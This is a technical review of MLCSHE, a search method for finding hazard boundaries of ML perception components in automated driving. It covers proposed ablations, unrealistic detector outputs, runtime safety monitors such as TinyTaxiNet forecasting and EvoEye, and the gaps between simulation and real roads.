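The missing test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one feature at a time to see what it contributes. For MLCSHE, they would compare four versions, with one population or two, each with and without a rule that keeps individuals different from one another. All four would use the same fitness function and budget, and researchers would put equal effort into tuning each version's mutation and crossover rates.

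Sharifi and colleagues did not compare design choices on the car because of the computing time required. Ten runs of each of the four versions would take about 100 days on one machine, or ten days on ten machines. The 100 days is substantial, but not much more than the 75 days of the original experiment.

The ablation would also need a check on the fitness function. One option is to simulate all 1,296 combinations of 36 random scenarios and 36 random behaviours, without evolution. If this grid found many more boundary pairs than ordinary random search, reusing scenarios and behaviours would be enough to raise the count. A more direct check is to run the same number of new random simulations around a sample of each method's pairs, and count only the pairs that still appear near the boundary.

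If a single population with a diversity rule then matched MLCSHE, engineers could use the simpler search. If MLCSHE still found two or three times as many pairs, the second population would be the most likely reason.

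## Is a boundary over arbitrary component behaviours useful?

MLCSHE's search generates the object detector's outputs itself, including some that a real detector would never produce. For example, it can have the detector report a pedestrian drifting across an empty road for a whole run, or a vehicle whose bounding box starts tall and thin and ends short and wide. Critics can therefore object that part of the hazard boundary consists of impossible cases, however well the search works.

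Sharifi and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell in advance which behaviours a detector could never produce, and that these behaviours do no harm because a safety monitor will never encounter them.

It is hard to tell which outputs a detector will never produce. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the conditions that make perception models fail. A model may meet something it has no label for, such as a dog in the road. A camera may develop faulty pixels, or an attacker may paint lines on the road that the model takes for lane markings. If engineers ruled out every output that their detector hadn't produced in tests, they would also rule out some of the errors it makes in conditions like these, and some that its successor makes.

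The claim that impossible behaviours do no harm is weaker. A monitor may never encounter them, but the search still has to simulate them, and their outcomes affect the scores of possible behaviours.

### What impossible behaviours cost the search

A rough calculation suggests that impossible behaviours are common, at least at the start. If the first population places every edge of an object's first and last boxes at random, the ratio of width to height changes by a factor of more than 2.5 for about 64% of objects. A real car's box changes by about that much when the car turns from a rear view to a side view. Larger changes can occur, for instance when another vehicle hides part of the car, but most of these objects would be very strange. The fitness function ignores realism, so selection removes them only if they happen to score badly.

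An impossible pair takes as long to simulate as any other. If only one pair in five were possible, 1,300 simulations would include 260 useful ones. A pair needs at least 35 simulated neighbours to pass at a closeness threshold of 0.10, so the search would have to run about 175 simulations nearby to get 35 possible ones.

Impossible pairs also distort the share of unsafe neighbours, which determines the fitness. Here are three invented neighbourhoods, each with 20 possible and 80 impossible pairs:

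| Neighbourhood | Unsafe possible pairs | Unsafe impossible pairs | Unsafe share of all pairs | Unsafe share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 10% | 0% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 10% | 40% |
| C | 2 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 62% | 10% |

With a threshold probability of 10%, MLCSHE would place A and B on the boundary and C deep in the unsafe region. In practice, A is harmless and C is on the boundary. The error in B is the most dangerous, because a monitor that used B as the boundary would permit behaviours that break the rule 40% of the time. The authors' reply doesn't cover this case, since those behaviours would occur on the road.

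Sharifi and colleagues themselves stopped evolving every box separately because the results were unrealistic. They would have had no reason to change the encoding if unrealistic behaviours did not matter.

Engineers could check how realistic the evolved detector outputs are without running new simulations. MLCSHE stores the camera images from each run, so engineers could feed these to several real detectors and compare the outputs with the evolved ones. They could then give less weight to pairs of scenario and behaviour that no detector came close to. Including some poor detectors and some blurred images would keep the boundary from depending too much on one model. Compositional falsification avoids unrealistic behaviours by starting from the real model's errors, but its results apply only to that model.

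### How boundary pairs would train a monitor

Much research on monitors aims to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some of these inputs are harmless and that familiar inputs can also be dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* instead describes a monitor that learns readable rules about when a detector makes mistakes, using real driving data labelled with conditions such as weather, street type, time of day and image contrast. The rules predict only the detector's errors, so a separate safety argument is needed to connect those errors to accidents.

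Engineers could use MLCSHE's results to train a monitor that predicts accidents directly. For each pair, the archive holds the scenario, the images, the detector outputs and the verdict. Engineers would cut each run into short overlapping stretches and label each one by whether the car broke its rule in the next few seconds. This requires the time of the violation as well as the verdict. The monitor would learn to predict the label from the scenario and the latest detector outputs. On the road, it would receive the real detector's outputs and trigger the fallback when the predicted danger passed a limit.

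Pairs near the boundary should be good training material because they contain the small differences that separate safe runs from unsafe ones. But the monitor also needs many examples of ordinary driving, or it may raise false alarms. Few of MLCSHE's runs resemble ordinary driving with a good detector.

There could also be too few boundary pairs. Sharifi and colleagues judged even MLCSHE's results insufficient for monitoring when the pairs had to be more than 0.3 apart. They also consider it extremely difficult to explain why wrong outputs lead to violations in some scenarios and not in others, so engineers couldn't easily derive rules from the boundary.

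Sharifi suggests two other uses that need no monitor. After retraining a detector, engineers could check that it produces no output sequence known to be dangerous in a given scenario. A regulator could run the same check without seeing a manufacturer's design. Gaps in the boundary would be a serious weakness in both cases, because a detector could avoid every listed sequence and still produce a dangerous one that the search missed.

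### A monitor trained on a real network's runs

In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained a monitor on runs with a real network instead of boundary pairs. The network, TinyTaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline and how far its heading is off, and a simple controller steers to correct both. The aircraft has to stay within 5 m of the centreline and keep its heading within 5° of it.

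They ran 1,996 scenarios in X-Plane, a detailed flight simulator, varying the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. They chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into equal slices and draws one value from each, so the sample covers every range evenly. The runs lasted about 200 s on average.

For the centreline rule, the monitor forecasts the safety margin

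*y*_t = |*c*_t| − 5

where *c*_t is the distance from the centreline in metres at time *t*. Unlike a falsifier's robustness, this margin is negative when the aircraft is safe. The monitor's inputs are the scenario and the last nine seconds of both the network's estimates and the actual margin. It forecasts the margin for each of the next three seconds, which is the minimum time the study allows for a person to take control.

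Each forecast is a range of values. At the 0.95 quantile, the monitor uses a value that the true margin should exceed only 5% of the time. It warns if

max(*ŷ*_t+1, *ŷ*_t+2, *ŷ*_t+3) ≥ 0

Suppose the median forecast puts the aircraft 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 m from the centreline over the next three seconds, while the more cautious 0.95 quantile puts it at 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2 m. Only the 0.95 quantile gives a reason to warn, because its last value is over 5 m.

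The study compared four forecasting models and trained each of them 30 times. The most accurate at this quantile was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that combines fixed settings with signals that change over time. A second, smaller case study used Dave-2, a network that steers a car, with 175 short episodes from a driving simulator. In the table, precision *P* is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall *R* is the share of violations that the monitor predicted. The F₃ score combines them but gives more weight to recall:

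F₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

| Requirement | Precision | Recall | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 0.515 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| Car within 5 m of the centre of the track | 0.714 | 0.918 | 0.892 |

A forecast took about 2 ms, though on a powerful data-centre processor.

### Why the centreline score flatters the monitor

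The score of 0.994 probably overstates how well the monitor predicts danger. In many runs, TinyTaxiNet followed an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 m away from it, so the violation continued for a long time. The monitor receives the actual margin, so in these runs it can score well just by predicting that the violation will continue.

The reported error counts imply about 49,000 unsafe stretches for the centreline in the test data. About 1,040 scenarios had centreline violations in that data, an average of about 47 stretches each. The test data came from the last fifth of each run, a period of at most 48 s. The aircraft therefore seems to have been outside the limit for nearly all of that period in most of these scenarios.

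Heading violations were much shorter. Going by the counts, there were about 2,300 unsafe stretches in 437 scenarios, or roughly five per scenario. Even a one-second violation makes three stretches unsafe, so the monitor had to anticipate most of these events. The heading result is therefore a better guide to how well the monitor forecasts. It missed almost one unsafe stretch in five, and about half of its warnings were false.

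The monitor had also trained on the earlier part of every run in the test data. This is normal practice in forecasting, but such a test doesn't show how well the monitor would work in a new scenario.

The monitor was trained only on real networks' outputs, so impossible behaviours can't distort it. But unlike MLCSHE's boundary, it may become outdated when engineers replace the component. Each case study in the forecasting work used a single network, and a new network might make errors that were absent from the monitor's training data.

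Sharifi connects the two projects by proposing that monitors could be trained on boundary samples, and that longer MLCSHE searches could supply more of them. The thesis reports no test of this, and its chapter on future work covers other topics, such as faster searches and monitors for several requirements at once.

A direct test would be to train the same forecaster separately on three sets of 1,300 runs: MLCSHE's pairs, random pairs, and Latin hypercube scenarios with a real detector. Researchers would then switch to a different detector and compare how many violations each trained forecaster caught at the same false-alarm rate. Simulating the training runs would take about a week on one machine, with two simulations in parallel.

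### EvoEye: searching for the monitor's mistakes

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) improves a monitor using simulated scenarios that the monitor gets wrong. The monitor reads the messages that Apollo's modules send each other while Apollo runs in CARLA. These messages contain the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the driving commands. The monitor uses the last ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds.

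After some initial training, a search runs new scenarios and scores each one by the monitor's average error:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

Here *s*ᵢ is the monitor's risk score for frame *i*, from 0 to 1, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 otherwise. False alarms and missed collisions both raise *f*, but correctly predicted collisions do not.

The search then picks an earlier scenario at random and decides whether to try a similar one or a completely new one. The choice depends on the scenarios already simulated nearby. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their errors, and *D* measures how crowded the area is on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of staying there is

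*V* = ½(μ + 2σ)(1 − *D*)

The probability of trying a similar scenario rises with *V*, from 0.15 to 0.85. A high σ means the monitor does well in some nearby scenarios and badly in others, which may mark the edge of a blind spot. The factor (1 − *D*) steers the search away from crowded areas, whereas MLCSHE's fitness function rewards pairs with many neighbours.

EvoEye retrained the monitor after every ten new runs, for five rounds. Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with the same amount of random sampling and with AVFuzzer, a genetic algorithm that searches for collisions. They tested on a motorway where other vehicles cut in and at a junction without traffic lights. The table gives F₁ scores, which weight precision and recall equally, with the alarm set to go off in about 5% of safe frames. The hard cases are unsafe scenarios that the original monitor had missed under a stricter setting.

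| Test | Original monitor | Random scenarios added | AVFuzzer scenarios added | EvoEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, all cases | 28.4% | 31.3% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Junction, all cases | 64.8% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Motorway, hard cases | 36.5% | 40.7% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Junction, hard cases | 49.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 62.0% |

EvoEye clearly helped with the hard cases on the motorway, where it beat the next best method by 9.7 percentage points. Across all cases, it beat random sampling by only about one point in each setting. These figures are averages of three runs, and the original monitor's motorway score had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the one-point leads could be due to chance.

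Adding scenarios from AVFuzzer, which searches for collisions, to the training data left the monitor's overall scores almost unchanged, so data from failures isn't automatically good training material. Boundary pairs might be more useful, since AVFuzzer doesn't search for the edge of the unsafe region.

None of these monitors is close to ready for use. After EvoEye's retraining, the motorway monitor still missed 46% of unsafe frames, and more than three-quarters of the frames it flagged were safe. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a three-second horizon doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

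The number of simulations MLCSHE needs weakens the case for a boundary that remains valid after retraining. The motorway monitor used 107 runs for its initial training and about 50 more for EvoEye's updates. MLCSHE's 1,300 simulations would be enough to build a new monitor for each of the next eight or so detectors. The comparison is rough because each monitor covers a single traffic situation, while MLCSHE's scenarios include different roads and weather.

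### Driving models with no detector to override

MLCSHE needs a component whose outputs it can replace. End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into driving actions or a planned path, and may have no list of detected vehicles for a search to change. Cheng and colleagues report growing interest in these models, although modular systems are still widely used.

A search could still replace the model's final output, since MLCSHE can represent a network that sets the steering angle. But then little of the controller would remain downstream, and the boundary would mostly show which movements physically lead to a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of formulas for safe distances, already estimates this without a search. In the EvoEye experiments, a monitor based on those formulas caught 31.8% of unsafe frames on the motorway and 26.9% at the junction, compared with 47.0%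 and 76.3% for the original learned monitor.

Monitors also lose information when a system has no intermediate outputs. Cheng and colleagues tested versions of their monitor that read outputs from only some of Apollo's modules, each set to raise an alarm in about 1% of safe frames. The F₁ scores were 26.1% on the motorway and 61.2% at the junction when the monitor read only the detected objects and their predicted paths. They fell to 5.1% and 34.2% when it read only the planned path and the driving commands, which are the kinds of output an end-to-end model would still provide. Apollo has separate modules, so this is indirect evidence about end-to-end models.

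Such a model can still be monitored. Dave-2 turns images directly into a steering angle, and the forecasting monitor reached an F₃ score of 0.892 with it. However, that monitor also received the car's actual distance from the centre of the track. On the road, another sensor would have to supply the safety margin, and Sharifi suggests a front radar that measures the distance and relative speed of an object ahead.

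### How the boundary could shift on the road

A boundary found in a simulator applies to the road only if the real car and traffic behave much like the simulated ones. Because MLCSHE replaces the detector's outputs, unrealistic images matter less than they would in a test of the detector itself.

Vehicle dynamics matter just as much. For the car approaching a stationary vehicle 25 m ahead, the 0.8 s limit assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s². If the real road is damp and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop instead of 12 m. The limit then falls to about 0.5 s, so a monitor that relied on the simulated limit would act too late.

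Sharifi lists weather-dependent road friction among the features a simulator should have, and expects fidelity to become less of a problem as simulators improve. In 2026, Sorokin and colleagues found that simple and detailed simulators often disagree. At least one simulator must be wrong whenever two disagree, so fidelity is still a problem.

In the EvoEye experiments, Apollo's perception modules processed simulated sensor data, whereas some earlier studies gave the driving system the true positions of other vehicles. Cheng and colleagues still warn that their monitor could be less accurate with real sensors, vehicle dynamics and traffic, and they have not yet tested it on real driving data.

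A monitor can learn from recorded drives instead of a simulator, as in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. But accidents are rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings contain much more information about detector errors than about collisions.

Engineers could instead check part of a simulated boundary on a closed track. Braking tests would be enough to correct the 0.8 s limit. For limits that depend on how the prediction and planning modules respond, engineers could feed MLCSHE's scripted outputs into a real car's software and let the car drive towards a soft dummy vehicle. Testing even 20 boundary pairs a few times each would show whether the real car starts to fail at about the same point as the simulated one.
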